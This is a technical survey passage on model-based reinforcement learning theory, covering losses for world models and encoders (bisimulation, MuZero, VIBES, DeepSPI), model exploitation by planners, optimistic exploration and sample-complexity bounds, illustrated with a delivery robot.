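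Randomness adds another problem. If a door is equally likely to be open or shut, the single picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which a camera would never record. The model must then predict what follows from a picture unlike any in its training data. Jiang cites a 2017 experiment in which models of raw pixels readily generated configurations that were impossible in the real system, and errors often accumulated afterward.

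Squared error is justified when the values inside the model are smooth, that is, when for some constant L

| V̂(x) − V̂(x̃) | ≤ L ‖ x − x̃ ‖

for every pair of states. If the real dynamics are deterministic too, a prediction that misses by a distance d changes the value by at most Ld. Suppose a robot observes its position directly, and moving it by a centimetre changes the value by at most 0.001. Predictions that are 2 cm off at each of 20 steps then cost at most 0.04 in total. At the top of a staircase, where a centimetre can decide whether the robot falls, L is far larger and the bound says little. Distances between images are worse still, since four pixels can separate an open door from a shut one.

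Control of linear systems with quadratic costs naturally satisfies the condition. If the noise in these systems is Gaussian with known variance, minimizing squared error is also equivalent to maximizing likelihood. This may explain why squared-error models work well in some control tasks.

### When the encoder chooses its own labels

Jiang points out that a model that predicts latent states instead of pictures still has these problems if it includes an image decoder, because the whole system is still a model of pictures, even if the latent space is small. Without a decoder, the model needs some other test of whether its latent states are right.

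The usual test comes from bisimulation, which groups situations together if, under every action, they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. An encoder whose latent states form such a grouping keeps enough information to find an optimal policy, and it can ignore the lamp in the robot's building. Since the current group and the action determine the distribution over next groups, an obvious training loss is the error in predicting the next latent state φ(x′) from the current one, φ(x), and the action.

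This works in theory if the true latent dynamics are deterministic and training brings the loss close to zero. With random dynamics, the encoder can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict, because it also produces the label φ(x′).

For example, suppose passers-by leave the door open or shut with equal probability at every step, and everything else is deterministic. The robot drives at the door in one step out of ten. One encoder keeps the room, the parcel and the door, and another drops the door. Both predict immediate rewards perfectly, since those depend only on the room and the parcel. The table gives the average prediction loss in nats.

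| | Encoder that keeps the door | Encoder that drops the door |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when predicting from the latent state | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lowest possible loss when predicting from the picture | 0.69 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.07 |

The first encoder has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 at every step from predicting the door's next position. The second has this loss only when the robot drives at the door and may or may not get through. Its overall loss is a tenth as large, but a robot that plans with it can't tell when driving forward will work.

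The difference in the last row identifies the right encoder. Jiang calls it the excess risk and notes that the learner can't compute it, because the middle row depends on the unknown environment and changes with the encoder. Maximum likelihood on pictures doesn't have this problem, because the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for all candidates. BRIEE avoids it by making all encoders predict the same function of the next picture and subtracting the lowest loss that any of them achieves.

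### Self-prediction and collapse

In the extreme case, an encoder gives every picture the same latent state and so predicts its own output perfectly. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that many existing methods aim for the same condition, called self-prediction, in which the history adds no information about the next latent state once the current latent state and action are known. Because the constant encoder satisfies this condition, the condition is useful only in combination with another.

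One option is to require correct predictions of reward, and another is to require correct optimal values. Ni and colleagues prove that the second implies the first. If Q(z, a) is the best achievable return after action a in latent state z, then the expected reward is

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) ]

and the latent state already determines everything on the right. An ordinary value-learning agent therefore needs only one additional loss, for predicting its next latent state.

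Their analysis of the practical losses agrees with Jiang's. These losses compare the prediction with a single sampled next latent state instead of the whole distribution, which makes them upper bounds on the ideal loss. The two are equal in deterministic environments, but in stochastic ones the gap can distort the choice of encoder.

Most methods prevent collapse with a stop gradient on the next latent state, so that training adjusts only the prediction to reduce the error between them. For linear encoders, Ni and colleagues prove that this preserves the encoder's initial rank, the number of independent directions its outputs span, provided the predictor is always fully fitted. They also tested encoders with 50 outputs, all starting at full rank, on simulated robots. Without the stop gradient, the encoders fell to low rank and earned lower returns. With it, they lost much less rank. The proof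 doesn't cover deep networks, and none of these robot tasks used images.

Other methods use different guards:

- TD-MPC and SPR, two agents that predict their own latent states, take their targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes.
- *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains distances between latent states to match how differently the states behave. A single point for all states would minimise that loss, so the method also requires each latent number to vary across the data.
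- *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) deals with rare rewards. When almost all rewards are zero, reward differences vanish and the usual bisimulation distance shrinks to nothing. The method uses predicted rewards, whose random error keeps states apart.

Self-prediction often helps in practice. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, added a self-prediction loss, which brought the largest gain of its three changes, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with prediction of the next encoded image, using a stop gradient. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also relies on internal prediction alone. According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), it matches the reconstructing Dreamer on Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft, where earlier versions without reconstruction had fallen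 short. Guards such as the stop gradient rule out the constant encoder, but not the encoder that drops the door, because that one still distinguishes rooms and parcels.

### A wrong model with a lower MuZero loss

The MuZero loss avoids the labelling problem because every model has to predict the same observed rewards. Jiang constructs two cases in which the loss is still lower for a wrong model than for the correct one, or fails to reveal that a model is wrong. These examples use a version of the loss that covers only rewards, up to the end of each recording, whereas MuZero predicts both rewards and values, five steps ahead.

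The robot's cupboard can illustrate the first case. Whatever the robot does first, the cupboard opens and the parcel is on the left or the right shelf with equal probability. Reaching to the parcel's side earns a reward of 1, and reaching to the other side earns 0. In a wrong model, the parcel is always on a middle shelf, and reaching to either side earns 1/2. The recordings come from a robot that acts at random.

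To compute the loss, the model starts from the closed cupboard, samples a next state, replays the recorded reach and predicts the reward. Suppose the robot reached left. The real reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the shelf. The true model samples its own shelf, independently of the real one, so it also predicts 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its prediction is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1, so its expected loss is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its error is always 1/2 and its loss is 1/4.

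| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with one sampled prediction | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Loss if the model averages its predictions first | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Return the model predicts for the best policy | 1 | 1/2 |

The best policy looks at the shelves and reaches to the correct side, which always earns 1. Under the wrong model, its value is only 1/2. If the robot could instead do another job for a certain reward of 0.7, a planner using the wrong model would choose that job and earn 0.3 less than it could have. More data wouldn't help, because the training losses here are already those for infinitely many recordings.

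Averaging the true model's predictions before comparing them with the real reward removes the wrong model's advantage, but only gives the two models the same loss. They tie because the loss is computed by replaying the recorded actions without using the states in between, and both models predict the same average reward for a fixed reach. They differ only in how much the robot can gain by looking before it reaches.

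The usual measure of coverage is satisfied even though the middle shelf never occurs in the data, because the measure concerns only situations that occur in the real environment. Jiang also answers the objection that poor coverage is to blame by pointing out that the true environment could include the middle shelf with a small probability.

MuZero's transition function returns one next latent state for each action, so it can't represent a parcel that may be on either shelf. Predicting the middle shelf fits these rewards at least as well as any other single prediction. Stochastic MuZero, a variant for games of chance such as backgammon, allows several outcomes.

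### Deterministic dynamics and one missing sequence

In deterministic environments, minimizing the MuZero loss gives the right predictions if the data are unlimited and contain every sequence of actions. The second case shows how much data this may take.

In the true environment, the robot chooses left or right at each of H steps, but the choice never changes its state. The reward depends only on the last action, with 1 for left and 0 for right. In the wrong model, the state records all the choices made so far. This model predicts the same rewards, except for a reward of 100 for going right at every step.

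A robot that acts at random goes right H times in a row with probability (1/2)^H. All other recordings are consistent with both models, so the loss on them doesn't distinguish the two. For H = 20, that sequence occurs about once in a million episodes, and for H = 100 about once in 10^30. A planner that uses the wrong model will go right every time and get 0 instead of the predicted 100.

The data have excellent coverage by the usual measure. The true environment has one state per step, and the random robot takes each action half the time, so C_π is at most 2 for every policy. A model trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next state would therefore learn quickly. The wrong model makes an error as soon as the robot goes right and its state doesn't record the choice. The MuZero loss doesn't compare states, so training with it requires data that cover whole sequences of actions, for which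 the corresponding ratio is 2^H.

One could object that the definition of coverage is at fault, because the data cover almost none of the states the wrong model generates. Jiang considers this objection reasonable. The simulation lemma also holds with the model and the environment exchanged, and the relevant coverage is then of the states π visits inside the model. The counterexample fails that condition. The condition also has a practical advantage, because a learner can inspect its own model but not the true environment.

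Neither case shows that the MuZero loss fails in every environment. Jiang cites a 2023 result that may justify the loss for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Theorists better understand the losses behind HOMER, which compares real transitions with fake ones, and MusIK, which predicts earlier actions.

### Correcting the loss for randomness in the model

*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proved that MuZero's way of learning values is biased in random environments, even with a perfect model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a family of similar losses. In that paper, a loss is calibrated if, whenever some candidate meets the real goal, any candidate with the lowest loss also meets it. When the loss is used only to train the model, the goal is for the model to give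 the correct average value of the next state.

If the model samples its prediction, the expected loss has three parts: the squared error in the average value, the variance of the values the model predicts, and the variance of the real outcomes. Only the first part should matter, and the third is the same for all models. The second favours models that are too certain. In the cupboard example, the true model has an expected loss of 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while the wrong one has 0 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/4.

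The correction estimates the middle part and subtracts it. An agent usually can't repeat a real transition from exactly the same picture, but it can sample the model as often as it likes, and two samples are enough for the estimate. With this change, the loss is calibrated for training the model. In Jiang's example, the true model's loss falls to 1/4, which ties with the wrong model's. This is consistent with calibration because both models have the correct average for each fixed reach. Calibration for one value function doesn't mean that the model evaluates every policy correctly.

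A second bias appears when the same loss also trains the value function, as in MuZero. In the earlier example, the robot ends up in room two or room three with equal probability. If the rooms' true values are 0.8 and 0.4, even a perfect model sometimes samples room two when the robot really went to room three, and training then moves the value of room two towards 0.4. With enough such pairs, both values end up at 0.6 and no longer show that room two is better. Subtracting the variance ensures only that the average is right, so values of 1.2 and 0 would fit as well. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and ordinary temporal-difference learning for the values, which trains each state's value towards its reward plus the value of the state that followed.

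Models that predict a single outcome have no variance to correct. Under continuity conditions, such a model can match the average value of the next state exactly, even in a random environment. For example, if a robot may end up in room two or three and the average value is 0.6, the model can predict an imaginary room worth 0.6. The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Adding a self-prediction loss can interfere with the match, because that loss pulls the prediction towards the average latent state. The value of the average state equals the average value only if the value is a linear function (plus a constant) of the latent state.

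Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random decision problems with known answers. It made no difference when the environment was almost deterministic and reduced the value error as randomness increased. They then trained agents to control simulated humanoids and dogs. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved agents whose MuZero-style loss trained both the model and the values, but it mattered less on the dog tasks. There, models with random outcomes did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic, so the best choice of model doesn't depend only on how random the environment is.

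### VIBES: comparing the model with an adversary

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, return to bisimulation and address the labelling problem directly. Their method, VIBES, replaces the reconstruction loss in Dreamer and leaves most of the rest unchanged. It maximises

L = Σ_t E[ ln p̂(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − ln p̂_adv(z_t | history) + ln p̂(r_t | z_t, a_t) ]

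The first term scores how well the model predicts the next latent state z_t from the previous one. The second subtracts the score of another network, the adversary, which makes the same prediction from all earlier images, actions and latent states. The third scores how accurate the reward predictions are.

In the example with the random door, the adversary supplies the row that the learner couldn't compute. With the encoder that keeps the door, the adversary can't predict the passers-by either, so both networks have a loss of 0.69 and the difference is zero. With the encoder that drops the door, the adversary can predict from the last picture whether the robot will get through, so its loss is 0.07 lower than the model's. The encoder can close this gap by putting the door back into the latent state.

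A constant encoder would also make the difference zero, but it would predict rewards badly. To predict rewards well, the latent state has to contain the information that determines them. The first two terms then require the latent state to contain whatever predicts that information one step earlier, and so on back through the episode.

### What Freed and colleagues prove

The main theorem for the method as implemented splits the objective into three parts:

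L = C − Δ − M

C depends only on the environment and the data. Δ is the information the history contains about the next latent state and reward beyond what the current latent state provides. M measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones given the latent state. Δ and M are never negative, so if the candidate models include the best predictors, maximising L selects the encoder with the smallest Δ. The theorem assumes an optimal adversary.

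A second theorem gives three conditions under which every encoder that maximises L groups histories into a bisimulation. First, some candidate encoder and model must make both predictions exactly as good as predictions from the full history, which is a form of realizability. Second, the data must cover all histories and actions. Third, the encoder must be identifiable, meaning that the distribution of latent states reveals how often each group of histories occurs.

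Freed and colleagues prove that their encoder can't meet the first condition in any interesting task. The encoder adds Gaussian noise to the latent state, so any history can produce any latent value. Predicting reward exactly from the latent value would therefore require the prediction for a given action to be the same after every history. But the violation may be tiny, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If two situations have latent states 0.1 apart, the noise moves one past the midpoint less than once in three million samples.

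Coverage is a bigger obstacle, because with four actions and twenty steps the delivery robot has about 10^12 possible action sequences, before counting what it might see. BRIEE has a proof that its exploration collects enough data, while VIBES has only Dreamer's bonus for random actions.

The theorems also don't let a developer calculate Δ from the training loss, because that would require knowing C and having a perfect adversary. Freed and colleagues don't bound how much a given Δ can reduce reward, so no equivalent of the simulation lemma connects their objective to the quality of a policy. They think existing results might lead to such a bound, but those results require a limit on the worst prediction error, and Δ is an average.

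Finally, the objective doesn't require the encoder to discard distractions, since an encoder that keeps the entire history also has Δ = 0. Training discourages the encoder from keeping the lamp because the model fixes the length of the latent vector and then adds noise, which together limit how much information the vector can hold. The theorems don't cover this effect.

### VIBES in benchmarks

The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, in which an agent controls simulated robots from images while videos play in the background, the robot's colour changes and the camera moves. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the tests used background videos it had not seen. The table shows the mean return over six tasks with 95% confidence intervals.

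| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method in the comparison | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES network trained to reconstruct images | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |

Replacing reconstruction in the same network raised the mean from 417 to 701, and about two-thirds of that gain remained without the adversary. Freed and colleagues suggest this is because the simulator is deterministic. If the images also show everything relevant, the adversary's term is constant and can't affect the encoder. The adversary was designed for latent states with random dynamics, so the suite is a weak test of it. Reconstruction isn't always worse. On the walking task, the reconstructing version scored 639 and VIBES 574, with wide margins of error.

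Two robot-arm tasks had photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. VIBES scored 562 for lifting a cube and 757 for turning a tap, compared with 607 and 851 for a DreamerV3 model with three times as many parameters. The differences were not statistically significant, and DreamerV3 had collected about twice as much experience. Without the adversary, two of six training runs on the tap task failed, which suggests that the adversary makes learning more reliable even when the background is static.

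To see what the encoders had kept, Freed and colleagues found the latent states nearest to each image in the cube task. For DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours had the same background room as the image, compared with 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the background completely would score about 1%.

An encoder that ignores whatever doesn't affect the reward is specific to one task. If the delivery robot's next job were to switch off lamps, it would have to learn a new encoder.

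## Whether the model is right where the data are thin

A training loss can test a model only in situations that appear in the recordings. Elsewhere the model has to extrapolate, and a planner tends to choose situations where the extrapolation is too optimistic.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 100 routes, and half the parcels arrive on time whichever route it takes. Its model estimates each route's success rate with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 0.75, even though the model is unbiased and the true rate is 0.5. Zidan and colleagues call this effect, model exploitation, a central concern for agents that learn from imagined rollouts, because a policy trained on those rollouts may adapt to flaws in the model.

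### An invented reward and a bad merger

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates the problem with two small decision processes, one of which has four regions. From the starting region, a familiar action leads through a second region to a third, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Another action leads from the start to a bad region, where every action gives a negative reward. The behaviour policy almost never goes there, so the learned model has hardly any data on the bad region and wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in it. As in the earlier example of the corridor and the stairwell, the error barely raises the average loss, but a planner that uses this model chooses the action that leads to the bad region.

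In the other example, the error comes from the encoder, which is adequate for the old policy but not for the new one. The agent lands in state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and in s₃ with probability ε, and the encoder gives both the same latent state. The old policy nearly always takes an action that is worth the same in both, so merging them does little harm. A second action earns 2 in s₂ but −2/ε in s₃. With ε = 0.1, an agent that tries it will usually receive 2. If the agent then switches to that action in the merged state, its average return is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is worse than before.

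### How accurate MuZero's model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how far this happens in practice. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions from a given state has one true total reward. They compared this true total with the total the model predicted for the same sequence.

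The predictions for the agent's own behaviour policy were almost perfect over short stretches. The error grew as the stretch approached the length used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 sequences from each state. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the behaviour policy was less likely to take. The pattern seemed to get clearer with more training, possibly because the policy becomes more deterministic and the agent records fewer alternatives.

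Unlikely sequences might be harder to predict, for instance because they end in a crash, but this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In another test, He and colleagues used models from different stages of training to evaluate policies from all stages, and each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. If some policies were just harder to predict, all the models should have been least accurate on the same ones. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies the agent learned later, so searching deeper in those models would not have revealed how good these policies were.

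To find out how much this limits planning, they replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts in the model and ran the search without the policy network. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. With the policy network restored, planning did better than that network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

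The suggestions speed up the search and keep it near actions the agent has often taken, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, the imagined paths had smaller value errors with the suggestions than without them. This may partly explain why MuZero plays well with a model that is unreliable elsewhere. He et al. warn against extending their conclusions to agents with additional losses, and suspect that a model trained with a richer signal, such as image reconstruction, would generalise better when data are scarce.

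### Newer measurements

DreamerV3, which does reconstruct its observations, has the same problem when it can't collect its own data. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary DreamerV3 agent on each of 31 tasks and recorded all its experience. A "passive" agent started from different random weights and learned only from those recordings. A "tandem" agent received the same batches in the same order as the original.

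In a small maze, only the original agent reached the goal. The places along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the recordings, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's, although all three had learned from the same data. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because only the original agent can test its model's predictions by acting on them, while the policies of the other two drift towards errors that nothing corrects.

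Performance dropped similarly on the other tasks, and model errors were much larger during the agents' own test episodes. Giving the passive and tandem agents a world model equivalent to the original agent's did not fully restore their performance, so the policy also contributes to the problem. Adding recordings of exploration helped, but recordings of experts alone were not enough. An agent that could collect some of its own data needed new interactions equal to only 6% of its recordings to catch up.

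*WoVR* (2026) reports a related failure in robots that learn in video models, where errors in long imagined rollouts can add up to a success that would not have happened in reality. The policy then learns to produce this false success. WoVR therefore starts its rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, which leaves less time for errors to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score how reliable each imagined rollout is. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a third system, World-VLA-Loop, which adds the updated policy's rollouts to the model's training data because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

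Planning doesn't always exploit the model's errors, though the evidence here comes from a single task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The method plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which probably limits the effect of model errors.

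### Sending the agent where the data are thin

An agent that keeps acting will eventually discover most of its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates. It can miss its underestimates, because it avoids the actions it underrates. Suppose the front route delivers 60% of parcels on time and the back route 90%, but the robot's model puts the back route at 30%. The robot always takes the front route, where the results match its model, so it never learns that the back route is better. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace this problem to work on adaptive control in the 1970s, which showed that a learner can settle on a model that is correct only about what happens under its own policy.

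The provable algorithms avoid this problem by using policy covers or bonuses for rarely tried actions. DreamerV3 has only a bonus for random actions, though several recent projects add more deliberate exploration.

SOMBRL, by Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, uses disagreement between models. It trains several models on the same recordings and treats the spread of their predictions, σ, as a measure of ignorance. The agent then plans in the average model for

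E^π[ Σ_t ( r_t + λ σ(x_t, a_t) ) ]

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, this total is at least the true return for every policy, with high probability. The rest of the proof uses this optimism much as BRIEE's does. Over N episodes, the agent's total shortfall compared with the optimal policy is at most on the order of

Γ_N^{3/2} √N

where Γ_N measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. For many smooth systems, Γ_N grows only as a power of log N, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

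The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state directly, so there is no encoder to learn. It also assumes that the dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions. The agent learns them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. For the most common choice of smooth functions, the power of log N in the bound is the number of state and action dimensions plus one. If a 64 by 64 image served as the state, the power would exceed 4,000, and the bound would be useless.

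Adding the bonus to Dreamer made little difference on most image-based tasks, but it helped on a finger-spinning task and in the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer got no reward. It also helped when Sukhija and colleagues penalized large actions, which discourages exploration. They also tested the bonus on a real model car, using a different base algorithm. The car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes with the bonus, but without it the car succeeded in only one of five attempts and mostly stayed where it was in the others.

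Mete and colleagues put the optimism into the model itself. Their starting point is a principle from 1982, which picks the model p that maximises

α(t) · max over π of J_p(π) + (1/t) Σ ln p(x′ | x, a)

The first term is larger for models in which a high return is possible, and the second is larger for models that fit the t recorded transitions. The robot has few recordings that contradict a higher estimate for the back route, so the first term can raise that estimate until the route is worth trying. In small, directly observed problems, the method converges to an optimal policy if α(t) shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t. The version for DreamerV3 keeps α fixed at 0.0001 and approximates the maximisation with gradient steps. Mete and colleagues leave the convergence of this version to future work.

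On 26 Atari games with 400,000 frames each, this version raised DreamerV3's average score from 97% to 153% of a human player's. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for all but about one percentage point of that gain. In Krull, the median run was worse than DreamerV3's (7,215 points compared with 8,955), so a few exceptional runs must have produced the gain. The improvement in Up N Down is more reliable, because the median rose from 14,185 to 51,325. In longer runs on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, this version's return was nearly twice DreamerV3's. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) reports modest gains from rewarding the agent for reaching latent states where several reward predictors disagree.

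An agent that learns only from recordings can't collect more data where they are thin, so it has to avoid those situations. Some methods for training these agents, including MOPO (2020), lower the reward where the model is uncertain. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play has a similar effect.

### DeepSPI: limiting each change of policy

DeepSPI, the algorithm of Delgrange and colleagues, combines fresh data with a limit on how far the policy may move at each update. "SPI" stands for safe policy improvement, which means that a new policy should not be much worse than the old one. Let π_b be the policy that collected the latest data and π the new one. The size of the change is the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely:

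D = max over (x, a) of π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

The theory requires that D be at most a constant C between 1 and 1/γ, and that no action's probability fall below 2 − C times its old value.

Two losses measure the model's accuracy on the old policy's data. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the real distribution of the next latent state, meaning how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Both come from DeepMDP, a 2019 method that adds them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to improve its encoder. For environments with episodes that always end, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

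| J(π) − J_M(π) | ≤ T · ( L_R/γ + K L_P ) / ( 1/D − γ )

where J and J_M are now discounted returns in the environment and the model, T is the average episode length under π_b, and K limits how quickly values in the model can change from one latent state to another.

The proof follows one step of the new policy. Let e be the average gap between true and predicted values in the situations that the old policy visits. The new policy takes any action at most D times as often as the old one, so the errors of a single step contribute at most D(L_R + γK L_P). After that step the same kind of gap remains, discounted by γ and again enlarged by at most D. This gives

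e ≤ D ( L_R + γ K L_P ) + γ D e

which has a finite solution only if γD is below 1. That is why D has to stay below 1/γ. The factor T appears because the start of the episode makes up only one in T of the recorded steps, so the gap there can be T times the average.

The simulation lemma needs the model to be accurate wherever the new policy goes. Here, accuracy on the old policy's data is enough, as long as the new policy stays close. It follows that

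J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) − ζ

where ζ is the earlier bound with 1/(1/D − γ) replaced by 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ). If the model predicts a gain larger than ζ, the real return also improves.

The limit prevents the policy from jumping to the region with the invented reward. With C = 1.01, an action with a probability of 0.1% needs about 625 updates to reach 50%. The agent collects new data after each update, so the recordings increasingly show what the region is actually like.

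Another theorem shows that if the losses are small, then for nearly all pairs of situations, a small distance between latent states implies a small difference in value. The exceptions may make up a share δ of the data, where δ is proportional to the losses, so a harmful merger of two situations could still go undetected if it involves a state rarer than δ.

Delgrange and colleagues also prove that the policy improves steadily and converges to the optimum if every update stays within the limit. This result assumes finitely many states, data from all of them and exact knowledge of which actions are better than average, so it doesn't bound the number of episodes needed. On the hundred-step combination lock, an agent that starts with random actions would still almost never see the main reward.

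### From the theorem to an algorithm

Enforcing a strict limit on every action in every situation is difficult, so DeepSPI builds on PPO. PPO "clips" its objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a chosen fraction. DeepMDP's losses can undermine this, because they change the encoder, and a change in the encoder also changes what the policy does. DeepSPI therefore places the model losses inside the clipped objective. Where PPO uses the advantage A(x, a), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average, DeepSPI uses

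A(x, a) − α_R ℓ_R − α_P ℓ_P

where ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the reward and transition errors on a single recorded step. The agent trains the encoder, model and policy together on data from its current policy. In the Atari runs, it collects eight steps from each of 128 parallel games before every update.

A small maze tests the representation theorem. The agent sees the maze as an image and enters an upper corridor with probability 0.8 or a lower one with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1. Moving up earns about 5 in the upper corridor and loses about 47 in the lower one. PPO's encoder merged the two end cells, and its policy always moved right, earning a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI kept the cells apart and learned to move up only in the upper corridor, which earned a return of about 8.

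### The bound at a discount of 0.99

With γ = 0.99, D must stay below 1/0.99, or about 1.0101. The table shows how much the bound multiplies the combined loss L_R/γ + K L_P when episodes last 1,000 steps.

| Largest increase in an action's probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None (D = 1) | 100,000 |
| 0.5% (D = 1.005) | 199,000 |
| 1% (D = 1.01) | 10,100,000 |
| 10% (D = 1.1) | no bound |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no discounted return can exceed 100, so at D = 1.005 the bound is informative only if the combined loss is below 0.0005. The transition loss must be smaller still, because it is also multiplied by K. With discrete latent states and rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, the general value of K is 2/(1 − γ) = 200, so the bound multiplies the transition loss by about 40 million.

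Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested a related bound on 525 combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model. Their bound is for deterministic environments and is based on the model's worst errors. It held every time, and the median overestimate was 29-fold in one group of tests and 286-fold in the other. In a few cases it was almost exact. If DeepSPI's bound were 286 times too large, correcting for that would still leave a multiplier of about 700 at D = 1.005.

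The Atari experiments don't meet the theorem's condition. They use a discount of 0.99 and a clip range of 0.1, which lets an action's probability rise by 10%, about ten times the permitted change, before removing the incentive to raise it further. Clipping isn't a strict limit, so the probability can rise by more than that. For the bound to apply at D = 1.1, the discount would have to be below 0.909, and rewards more than about a dozen steps away would then count for little. Delgrange and colleagues set the clip range to the theorem's limit, 1/γ − 1, only in the maze. They describe DeepSPI's Atari performance as compatible with its guarantees, but the bound on the gap between model and environment doesn't cover those runs.

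### Results on Atari

Delgrange and colleagues compared DeepSPI with PPO and with PPO plus DeepMDP's losses on 57 Atari games, with eight training runs per game. To make the games less predictable, the previous action repeated with probability 0.3, and episodes began after a random period of inaction. DeepSPI scored better overall than both. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

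Its average transition loss was also lower than DeepMDP's, by 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while their reward losses did not differ significantly. Both losses measure error in situations the current policy visits, so they don't show whether the model is better in situations the agent rarely reaches.

In these runs the policy learned from real experience, and the model only shaped the encoder. A variant called DreamSPI trains the policy on imagined rollouts of eight steps, which tests the model more directly. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO, DeepMDP and DeepSPI. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this to its need for data, since it trains its model only on fresh experience, whereas Dreamer reuses old experience. DreamSPI's discount of 0.995 would allow a change of only 0.5% per update, but it uses the same 10% clip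 range.

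## Why the proofs do not simply extend to larger problems

BRIEE's bound grows with the eighth power of the number of latent states, so it is useful only when there are few of them. A warehouse in which each of fifty parcels can be on any of ten shelves has 10^50 states. Theorists have algorithms for some problems of this size when the agent observes the state directly and the problem has other structure, such as values that are linear in a few known features. Amortila and colleagues studied whether an agent that sees only images could learn an encoder and run one of these algorithms on its output. They found that for most of the well-studied kinds of structure, this doesn't work without a large increase in data.

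### A million candidate encoders

Take a class of decision problems in which the agent sees the state, and let comp be the number of episodes that suffice to find a near-optimal policy in any of them. Now replace each state with pictures. As in a block MDP, every picture determines its latent state and the class Φ contains the true encoder, but there may be any number of latent states. Amortila and colleagues call the original class statistically modular if, for every Φ,

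episodes needed with pictures ≤ a polynomial in comp and log|Φ|

This standard is lenient because the polynomial can have any degree. They prove that it can fail even when the learner knows the latent dynamics and rewards exactly and only has to learn the encoder.

The construction consists of N binary trees with N leaves each. For the delivery robot, this could be an estate of a million identical buildings with a million rooms each. The robot starts outside a random building and reaches a room through about 20 left-or-right choices. In building number i, the parcel belongs in room i. A robot that sees the building's true number needs no training, so comp is zero.

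Now suppose the signs on the buildings are all wrong by the same unknown amount, wrapping round at a million. Each sign still belongs to only one building, and the class of a million encoders, one for each possible shift, contains the true one. But the buildings are identical inside, so only the reward provides information about the shift, and a failed delivery rules out just one possibility. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, whereas the lower bound grows as N / log N, which is about 72,000 when N is a million. More computing power can't help because the data doesn't contain the missing information.

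In general, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least on the order of

min{ √|S|, 2^(cH) / H, |Φ| / log|Φ| }

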